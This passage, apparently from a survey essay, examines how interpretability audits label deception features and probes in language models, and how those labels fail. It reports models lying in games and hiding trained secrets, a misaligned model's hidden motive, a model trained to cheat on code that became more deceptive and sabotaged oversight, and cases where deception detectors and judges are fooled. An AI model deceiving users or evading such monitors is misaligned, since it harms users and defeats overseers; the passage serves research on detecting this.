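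But a feature's contents may be related even if their causes are separate. A smoke alarm might respond to smoke through one sensor and to heat through another, but both are signs of fire. Similarly, a feature for deception could receive input from units that detect false claims and units that detect evasive wording. An auditor who split it by its inputs might lose a category that the model uses as a whole. The fourth test would help, but someone would still have to decide which effects count as similar.

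Some evidence suggests that strange combinations of features are not always accidents. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, 2026) reports that two small models shared some counterintuitive overlaps between features, and that interventions based on these overlaps had predictable effects on much larger models. If superposition packed concepts together at random, different models should rarely produce the same combinations. But the shared overlaps don't show that each combination is a meaningful category, since models trained on similar text could share quirks.

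### New words for a model's concepts

If the evidence suggests a real category that people have no word for, an auditor still has to name it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for inventing new words. They start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, which makes interpretability partly a problem of communication.

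Familiar words encourage people to see what they expect, which is one reason to use new ones. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of text reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it detects "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in unknown ways. An auditor could likewise call a feature "deception<sub>M</sub>" and note that it includes actors' lines.

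New words also need a useful level of detail. People would hardly ever use a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, while a word as broad as "thing" conveys almost nothing. A word can also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat", which is awkward to do with a paragraph-long description.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained each new word's embedding on examples of preferred responses and left the rest of the model unchanged. When they used the words in ordinary prompts, one let them control the length of the model's responses, and another produced more varied responses.

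Researchers used both of these words to teach a human concept to a model. Auditors more often need to learn a concept from a model, which is harder because nobody can install an embedding in a person. A third word in the study, "good<sub>M</sub>", stands for the model's own concept of a good response. Using it in prompts can help researchers see which responses fit that concept.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough if the description is long enough, but think that long descriptions make communication too cumbersome. They also answer the objection that models will come to share our concepts as they improve, arguing that systems that outperform people will probably widen the gap, as AlphaGo's unexpected 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol suggested in 2016.

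They also acknowledge that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. Inventing a name for "mazes and hairy dogs" wouldn't make it a useful category, and might hide that it isn't one. A new word is therefore most useful once someone has shown that people can learn to apply it to new cases.

### Teaching a concept without naming it

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind with AlphaZero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Bau Lab's *Human Understanding & Self-Description*, a set of course notes, describes their procedure:

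1. Find directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate chess positions where a possible concept is present from positions where it is absent.
2. Choose positions that show the concept strongly and use them to train another AI, the student. Keep the concept only if the student then does better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions.
3. Discard concepts that are already common in human games.
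4. Test chess grandmasters on positions that involve the remaining concepts, let them study examples with AlphaZero's solutions, and test them again on new positions.

The four grandmasters who took part had all won world championship titles, and all four improved. They learned the concepts from examples, so nobody had to put them exactly into words. The result suggests that even the best human players can learn a category that is new to them.

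One way to validate a feature is to have experts study inputs that activate it and then predict whether new inputs will. This has an advantage over asking people whether the inputs look alike, because experts may at first see nothing in common between two inputs and then learn to recognize what they share. If they still can't predict new cases after studying many examples, the feature may be a mixture, or it may be a real category that is too hard for them to learn.

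But the improvement doesn't show that the players learned exactly AlphaZero's concept. They could have learned a simpler rule that usually gives the same move. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice, since there were only four players and their scores were compared only with their own earlier ones.

An audit for deception would also lack a standard like the one in chess, where AlphaZero's choice of move is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero wins. People could learn to predict when a "deception" feature is active, including on actors' lines, but that would only show that they had learned the feature's category, not that the category deserves the name "deception".

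### From activations to words and back

Another approach lets the model describe its activations in existing words, with as many words as it needs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic does this:

1. Record the audited model's activations at one token, in a middle or later layer.
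2. Give them to the verbalizer, a copy of the audited model that receives the activations in place of a token in its prompt. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the explanation to the reconstructor, a second copy that turns the text back into a list of activations.
4. Measure the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstructed ones. Train the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbalizer for explanations that lead to smaller distances.

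Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, these explanations don't need labels, because they are already text.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction's squared error with the typical squared distance of activations from their average. If the squared distance is 1 and the squared error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

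Untrained copies wrote nonsense when they received activations in this way, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Whether the words mean the same to people

Accurate reconstruction shows that the text contains information about the activations, but not that people would read that information correctly, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together and could develop a private code. Something like this happened in early experiments without the initial training on summaries, where the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstruction score went up.

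To check the later versions for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so it is unlikely that much of the information depends on exact words or their order.

But these tests wouldn't detect a word that covers different cases for the reconstructor than for people. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "deception" for actors' lines as well as lies, and the reconstructor learned to read it that way. Paraphrasing the word as "deceit" or translating it into French as *tromperie* would probably lead to the same reconstruction, but an auditor would still misunderstand the explanation.

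There is some evidence that people and the reconstructor read parts of the text differently. The explanations contain many false claims about the input. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. A reader would reject this as false, but it could still help the reconstructor by pointing to the right subject. Removing false claims related to the text generally harmed reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones, and removing true claims harmed it most, though these trends were noisy. Rewriting explanations to remove contradictions also lowered the score substantially, so statements that a careful reader would discard were apparently useful to the reconstructor.

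The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes over details and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

Experiments that edit the explanations give better evidence of shared meaning. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the explanation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

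In another test, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, as a person reading the edited text would expect. However, the model's behavior was sensitive to small changes in the setup, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.

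The researchers also examined whether explanations mention that the model is being tested. Such mentions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and generally became less common when the tests were made more realistic. Adding to the model's activations a direction associated with being tested made the mentions more common, and subtracting it made them less common. These changes are what a reader would expect, but the researchers caution that mentions in 20% of explanations don't mean the model assigns a 20% chance to being tested.

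The explanations can be useful even if some of their words are misleading. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor tried to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time with other tools. An auditor can check a lead by other means, so the explanation doesn't have to be right in every detail.

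Some concepts may still be missing from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold information it can't put into words, and that the verbalizer may add its own inferences. The initial summaries also introduced unknown biases. Scores of 0.6 to 0.8 leave 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Some of that variation may be unimportant, but it could include categories that are hard to describe in existing words.

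An auditor could test the meaning of a particular word more directly. For "deception", the auditor would collect lies, honest mistakes, bluffs and actors' lines, and record which ones lead the verbalizer to use the word. People who see only the explanations could then guess which kind of text each one came from. If they consistently mistook actors' lines for lies, they would be understanding the word differently from how the verbalizer uses it, however accurate the reconstruction was.

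## How a mismatch in similarity misleads an audit

An auditor who groups texts differently from the model can draw the wrong conclusion in four ways:

- **The feature covers less than its label.** A "deception" feature might be active on outright lies but not on misleading truths, so the auditor misses some deception.
- **The feature covers more than its label.** It might also be active on actors' lines, which would give the auditor false alarms.
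- **The model generalizes along a likeness that nobody tested.** Training on one kind of text might change its behavior on texts that people consider unrelated.
- **The judge model shares the audited model's blind spot.** If the feature misses misleading truths and the judge also considers them honest, the feature will get a good score.

Each failure can also have a more ordinary cause, such as a badly chosen threshold. Some experiments show that a difference in grouping caused the failure, but in many others it is only one possible explanation.

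### A detector that misses misleading truths

Suppose a detector catches 98% of outright lies and 30% of misleading truths. Its overall detection rate depends on the proportion of each in the test set.

| Test set | Lies caught | Misleading truths caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 lies, 100 misleading truths | 882 | 30 | 91.2% |
| 300 lies, 700 misleading truths | 294 | 210 | 50.4% |

The detector is the same in both rows. An auditor who reports 91.2% is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that nine-tenths of the model's real deceptions will be outright lies. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of deception avoids this assumption, but only if the auditor thinks of misleading truths as a separate kind and collects enough of them. A set of 200 deceptive texts in the first row's proportions would contain only 20 misleading truths, and the detector would usually catch between 2 and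 10 of them.

Something similar may have happened with a language model trained to spot human lies. In its original study, it correctly identified 78% of deceptive statements and 81% of truthful ones. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested it on statements in which people had embedded lies among truths. It still identified 76% of the truthful statements, but only 35% of the deceptive ones. The paper argues that overfitting, or learning quirks of the original data, would have lowered both figures. Embedded lies may therefore differ from the lies the model was trained on, but the result doesn't prove this, because a classifier that calls most unfamiliar texts truthful would produce the same pattern.

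### What counts as a case of deception

A detection rate also depends on who labeled the test cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Their target is strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. They describe three difficulties:

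- **Reflexes.** An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, without necessarily intending to fool anyone. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may likewise have learned only a response to a cue.
- **Role-play.** One honesty test, MASK, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President is questioning about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also narrated its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story.
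- **Changed beliefs.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to admit otherwise. The prompt may have changed what it believed about itself instead of making it lie.

Some researchers avoid the question of intent by studying lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says in its default role as a helpful assistant, even if the model is playing a character. They argue that false content can harm users whatever the model's reason for producing it.

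We can apply these standards to the six invented texts. The two definitions of a lie give the same verdicts here.

| Text | Strategic deception | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Outright lie | yes | yes |
| Misleading truth | yes | no |
| Honest true report | no | no |
| Honest mistake | no | no |
| Actor's line | no | yes |
| Poker bluff | yes | yes |

A perfect lie detector would therefore miss the misleading truth and flag the actor's line if an auditor used it to look for strategic deception. It would cover both less and more than the label "deception" without making a single mistake by its own definition. (The bluff counts under both standards, and Smith and colleagues even use bluffing at poker as an example of sophisticated deception. Someone who thinks the players' consent matters would reject both verdicts.)

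### Features that cover less than their labels

The clearest example of a feature that covers too little comes from text classification, not deception. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features help to classify text on 113 tasks. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the classifier usually ranks negative cases above positive ones.

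One task was to recognize whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B with the label "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. They also translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. This shows a mismatch, because the label describes a meaning but the feature depends heavily on the English wording.

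The evidence is less clear for deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the Fascists. The other players demand to know the model's side, and the model can win by lying. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then looked at features in a Gemma model whose automatic labels mentioned deception, such as "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech". Most were inactive during most of the lies, although one labeled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. Adjusting more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B didn't stop it from lying, but suppressing a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

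A lie in this game is like a poker bluff, since the players accept that others may deceive them. If the features follow a definition of deception that excludes bluffs, they should have been inactive. That can't be the whole explanation, because they were also inactive on some examples of a model concealing insider trading from its boss. It's also possible that the features respond when a model reads about deception but not when it deceives, or that their labels are bad. The researchers call their results preliminary, and some models played the game only a few times.

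Probes give more systematic evidence. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One kind of model believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers for which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They compared detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie, using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

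| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe applied after asking "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies above honest answers. Part of its failure therefore came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. An earlier study had also set a threshold incorrectly. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the error, the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

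To find out what else had gone wrong, the researchers prompted models without the extra training to keep the same secret about gender. The first and third detectors still did badly, so they had trouble with this kind of lie regardless of the training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its lower score on the trained models. A mismatch between kinds of lie is therefore a good explanation for the first and third detectors' failures, but not for the probe's.

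*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three. No kind of training data was best across all the test sets, and the mixture was never the best. An auditor therefore can't assume, as the invented example does, that misleading truths will be the ones a detector misses.

One of Moustafa and colleagues' test sets contained cases in which models falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Nearly all the probes ranked these cases backwards, with AUROCs of about 0.12 to 0.16. A probe trained on the same kind of case scored about 0.95, so the activations clearly contained useful information. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents such denials in the opposite way to fabrications. The probes may instead have learned something that usually accompanies lying but is reversed here, such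 as going along with a harmful request.

Specialized probes might help. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 16 kinds of deception by changing the instructions that told a model to be honest or dishonest. A general-purpose probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on ten test sets, with scores from 0.374 to 0.984. The best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is inflated because the probes were chosen after the results were known. On new data written to represent each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 kinds.

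The researchers also grouped probes that gave similar scores. The probe for bluffs fell into the same group as those for overt lies and partial truths, and the probe for harmless role-play fell into another. If this reflects how the model represents a poker bluff, it favors the definition that ignores the hearer's consent. But the bluff probe was trained on instructions to bluff, not on games of poker, and scores within the group were only moderately correlated (0.53 on average).

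### Features that cover more than their labels

A feature can score highly for a concept because it responds to an attribute that happens to accompany that concept. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single feature distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The AI texts in the collection more often ended with a period and the human ones with a space. Someone who labeled this feature "AI-written text" would have mistaken a pattern in the collection for what the feature detects.

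Tests of deception probes can have the same flaw. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) transferred perfectly to the other two. But every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognize the game. Testing it on a different subject couldn't reveal this because the two prompt formats stayed the same.

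Testing a probe on examples in a different format can reveal a mismatch in similarity. The five probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) were trained on pairs of identical answers, where only the instructions made one deceptive. Four of them scored above 0.95 on a new test set with the same design, but the best score was 0.706 on a set where the answers themselves differed. The probes may have been detecting instructions to deceive. The paper also gives model size as a plausible factor, since a similar probe for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.964 on the second set.

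Von Klinski and colleagues designed tests to separate truth from the attributes that usually accompany it. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in character, for example as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a prompt describing the character, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

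In a further test, they set truth against obedience. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give its answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, so it breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer obeys it. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
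| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The low scores in the middle column don't necessarily mean that the probes are wrong. When a model plays a flat-earther, its claims are like an actor's lines, and a probe that doesn't flag them may reflect a different definition of deception. This can't explain the last column, where no character is involved. There, the earlier probes ranked wrong answers that obeyed the instruction as more honest than right answers that broke it. This is the best evidence that deception probes can group texts in a way their labels don't suggest. Obedience affected the rankings more than truth did when the two conflicted, but this doesn't show that the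 probes ignore truth.

The new probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because its training also included cases where the instructions called for a wrong answer. Its 0.976 with the character prompts is more impressive. But avoiding the known mistakes isn't always enough. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. It must have been responding to some other attribute, which nobody has identified.

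Natarajan and colleagues found what may be the same problem in a more realistic case. The model was prompted to protect Boeing's reputation as its spokesperson, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software faults before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the general-purpose probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies classified it correctly. The researchers suspect that the general-purpose probe treats honesty as deceptive when a role calls for lying.

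### Likenesses that nobody tested

Even if every label is right, an auditor can test the wrong situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small set of programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the wider misbehavior did not appear. The model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

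Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what the model had learned. They produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and then:

1. recorded how active 2.1 million autoencoder features were on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning;
2. took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most;
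3. strengthened each one in the original model, and kept the ten that most reliably produced misaligned answers without making the model incoherent;
4. read the passages that activated those ten.

The most influential feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthened the characters who would give such advice.

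This comes close to showing a mismatch. Someone sorting the training data by subject would put car advice and insecure code in different groups, but both made the same feature more active, and changing that feature changed the model's behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of the activations before any fine-tuning and compares the effect of changing it with the effect of random changes. This answers the possible objection that the researchers found a persona because they were looking at already misaligned models.

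Personas are probably not the full explanation, though. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features that changed most in other models, whose misalignment rates after fine-tuning were 17% to 35%. Most of these features concerned things like conversation structure. Among the rest, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, and features for refusals and empathetic language became less active.

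An auditor risks testing only situations that look similar to the training data. Wang and colleagues trained one model to cheat on programming problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature had become more active. In another experiment, this feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A feature identified from one failure can therefore give early warning of a related one.

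The unexpected similarity doesn't have to involve bad behavior. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated bird names. It then behaved in other conversations as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by citing the telegraph as a recent invention. To a person, the training examples are about birds, but they also resemble what someone from that period would write. The model's behavior strongly suggests that it used the resemblance to nineteenth-century writing, but other explanations can't be ruled out without evidence from its activations.

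Subliminal learning looks like an even more extreme case. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student then answered "owl" to more than 60% of questions about its favorite animal, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Misaligned teachers could pass on misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

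The student may have acquired the preference for owls because it shared a starting point with the teacher, rather than because it grouped the numbers with owls. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and a model given the numbers only in its prompt did not acquire the preference. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting point toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Under either explanation, an auditor who checks the training data by reading it would find nothing wrong.

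Good behavior can also spread, or fail to spread, in ways people don't expect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehavior to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. So the examples that look more relevant to a person were less useful. An auditor who saw only the test scores could have concluded that both methods worked.

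Lindsey (2026), in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both findings would make sense if the models group situations differently than their trainers do. But neither source measured this, and a model could also have learned the format of a test or received too little training to change more widely.

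### Judges with the same blind spot

An auditor can use a judge model to look for all these failures, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the detector. The detector described earlier catches 294 of 300 lies and 210 of 700 misleading truths. Suppose the auditor doesn't know which texts are deceptive and has a judge label them. The judge recognizes all the lies, but in the last two rows it labels 490 of the misleading truths as honest.

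| Misleading truths that the judge recognizes | Deceptive texts, according to the judge | Caught by the detector | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 700 | 1,000 | 504 | 50.4% |
| 210, unrelated to those the detector catches | 510 | 357 | 70.0% |
| The same 210 that the detector catches | 510 | 504 | 98.8% |

Even a judge whose blind spots are unrelated to the detector's makes the detector look better than it is, because the hardest kind of case becomes rarer in the test. If the two share the same blind spots, the detector looks almost perfect. Adding more texts wouldn't help, because the judge would mislabel the new ones in the same way.

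At least one language model has roughly this blind spot. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a Mistral model judged whether texts written by people were deceptive and explained its decisions. Its explanations focused more on whether the statements were factually correct than on what the writer intended. It also tended to accept statements of personal belief as truthful. Such a model would probably judge the car seller truthful for mentioning the last inspection, even though he keeps quiet about the brakes. For the audit to fail, the audited model's features would also have to miss the same texts, which the study doesn't show for any model.

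*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar two models are by how much their mistakes overlap. It reports that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Llama 3.1 70B, scored about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The bias it found in judging answers could plausibly affect the labeling of features too, but the study did not test this.

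In Cooney and colleagues' experiment, the overlap came from using the models' written reasoning both to select test answers and to detect lies. Alongside the probes, they tested a judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read this reasoning. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, far better than the probes. But the researchers had already discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The test therefore excluded any lie that left no trace in the reasoning, and the judge could not be penalized for missing it. The researchers acknowledge that this partly explains the high score.

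In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) recommend combining detection methods that work in different ways, so that they are less likely to fail together. For a deception feature, this could mean having people label some of the true but misleading statements, or using cases where the facts establish what the speaker knew.

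## Whose similarity should decide: the arguments

Asking people to label the misleading truths assumes that their labels are the right ones. An auditor could define "deception" by what people group together, by what the audited model groups together, or by the harm the audit is supposed to prevent. The numbered arguments below are reconstructions, because the researchers closest to each position defend only part of it. There is no separate argument for judge models, because auditors mostly use them as a cheap substitute for human judgment.

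### The human standard

1. An audit answers a question that people have asked, such as whether a model deceives its users.
2. The answer is useful only if the people who receive it can understand it.
3. They will misunderstand it if its words cover different cases from the ones they have in mind.
4. So human categories should define the concept.

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) hold something close to the second and third premises. They argue that a representation is interpretable only to the extent that the person receiving it can understand it. They also warn that a label from an existing dataset may have a familiar name but a different meaning from the one the user gives that name.

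The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they don't fully support the conclusion. People can learn a definition that doesn't match their habits, as jurors do when a judge explains what counts as fraud. A new word, of the kind Hewitt and colleagues propose, could also prevent the misunderstanding. So the auditor must state a definition people can follow, but it needn't come from their intuitive sense of similarity.

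The conclusion also assumes that people share categories. Marconato and colleagues themselves call interpretability subjective. For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, but the word means nothing to the patient. Medin and colleagues report that people's similarity ratings agree fairly well, though perhaps less than one might expect. The ratings also change with context. People find a snake and a raccoon much more alike when they are thinking about pets.

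Some disagreements come from missing facts. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) notes that labels are typically error-prone when annotators, even experts, have to infer whether a statement is deceptive. Better evidence can correct such errors. Someone who learns that the garage never replaced the brakes, and that the seller didn't know, will reclassify the seller's claim as an honest mistake. But two people who know everything about a poker game can still disagree about whether the bluff was deception.

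### Experts and novices

Experts are a plausible choice to settle such disagreements. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, compared eight advanced doctoral students in physics with eight undergraduates who had just finished a course in mechanics. Each person sorted 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving them.

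The experts made 8.4 piles on average and the novices 8.6, and both groups nearly reproduced their piles when they sorted the problems again. But only five of the 20 kinds of pile that the researchers listed appeared in both groups. All eight novices put two problems about rotating disks in the same pile. Six of the eight experts paired two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved using the conservation of energy.

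The researchers then wrote 20 new problems that combined the same objects with different physical laws. In one pair, only the question at the end differed. A novice sorted the problems entirely by surface content. A physics professor sorted them by law, with one exception according to the researchers' classification. A fourth-year undergraduate used both. Each result comes from one person, and the professor had already spent time working out how to solve the problems. But the first study had found the same pattern, and *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (Wolf, 2012) describes many follow-up studies in physics and other fields.

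Expertise helps once someone has said what the grouping is for. The experts sorted the physics problems better because the task was to group them by method of solution, which depends on the relevant physical law. No similar law determines which cases of deception belong together. A fraud investigator and a professional poker player both know a lot about deception, but they might well disagree about whether bluffs count.

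Human categories may also fail to predict how the model works. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. It also finds that single units often respond only weakly to the concepts they supposedly represent, and don't play the same role as those concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* warns that people's ability to label a feature doesn't show that it matches a concept they use in their own reasoning. An auditor may therefore have a good human definition of deception and still find no feature that fits it.

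### The model standard

1. An audit has to predict what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tested.
2. What the model does on a new input depends on which other inputs it treats as similar.
3. A label based on any other grouping will therefore lead to wrong predictions.
4. So the model's own groupings should define the concept.

The idea of explanatory faithfulness in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) supports part of this. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, so predicting the same outputs is not enough. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that one of the most important reasons to prefer one explanation to another is that it succeeds on data collected after it was written.

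But they don't think a model can be understood purely on its own terms, because every explanation relies on some human theory. For example, anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that only a few are active at once.

The second premise treats "the model's groupings" as a single thing, and there are several reasons to doubt this:

- **Location.** According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a feature that researchers find may be only one of many internal representations of a concept. A model may represent "refusal", for instance, across several layers and components.
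- **Layer and training examples.** When a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on honest answers could be tracking either. In a game studied in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes of this kind read the true value at middle layers, but their readings reversed at later ones.
- **Task.** *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that detecting deception and controlling it can come apart. A grouping that is good for one may therefore be poor for the other.
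- **Available tests.** *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating one level as the real one. A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, which is a problem only if one set of features must be the true one. An auditor who appeals to the model's own notion of similarity therefore still influences the answer by choosing a layer, a measure and a level of detail.

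Knowing a model's concepts isn't enough to predict its behavior either. Chalmers notes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole proposition wouldn't show whether it was a goal, a belief or a supposition. In the car example, features for brakes, failure and the customer might be active both when the model plans to disclose the fault and when it plans to hide it. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's goals and judgments, but no existing method can produce one reliably.

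The model standard also makes it hard to say when a feature is wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a horse in poor light triggers the brain state that dogs usually trigger. We could say that the state represents dogs and is mistaken here, or that it represents "dogs, or horses in poor light" and is correct. We can't use a list of what triggers the state to decide which description is right.

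If deception is defined as whatever activates a model's "deception" feature, the feature can't have false alarms, even when it is active on actors' lines, so no audit could find any. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem by adopting three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent something only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations could misrepresent it. To test the last criterion, researchers can insert activations from a deceptive text while the model processes an honest one, and check whether the model then treats the honest text as deceptive.

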